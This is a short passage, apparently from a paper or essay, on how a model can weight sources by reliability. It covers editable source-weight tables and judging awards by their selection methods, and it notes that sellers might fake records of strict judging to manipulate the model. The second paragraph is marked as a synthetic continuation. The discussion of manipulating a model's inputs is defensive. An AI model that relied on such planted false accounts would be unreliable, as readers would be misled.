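Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their estimates, which need regular updates. Even with these updates, a reliable source can suddenly publish a lot of false information, for example after someone hacks its account. They suggest a system that updates its estimates continuously. Continuous updating is much easier when the source weights are stored outside the model, because a developer can edit a table in minutes, while retraining takes far longer and may change other behaviour.

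A model that evaluates awards by how they choose their winners should be harder to exploit than one that relies on their names, since it could detect that a prize had begun to honour most of its entrants. Sellers would respond to that too, by publishing false accounts of strict judging. But they would have to invent judges, entrants and rejected books, which takes more work than printing a medal and leaves more false details for a fact-checker to find.
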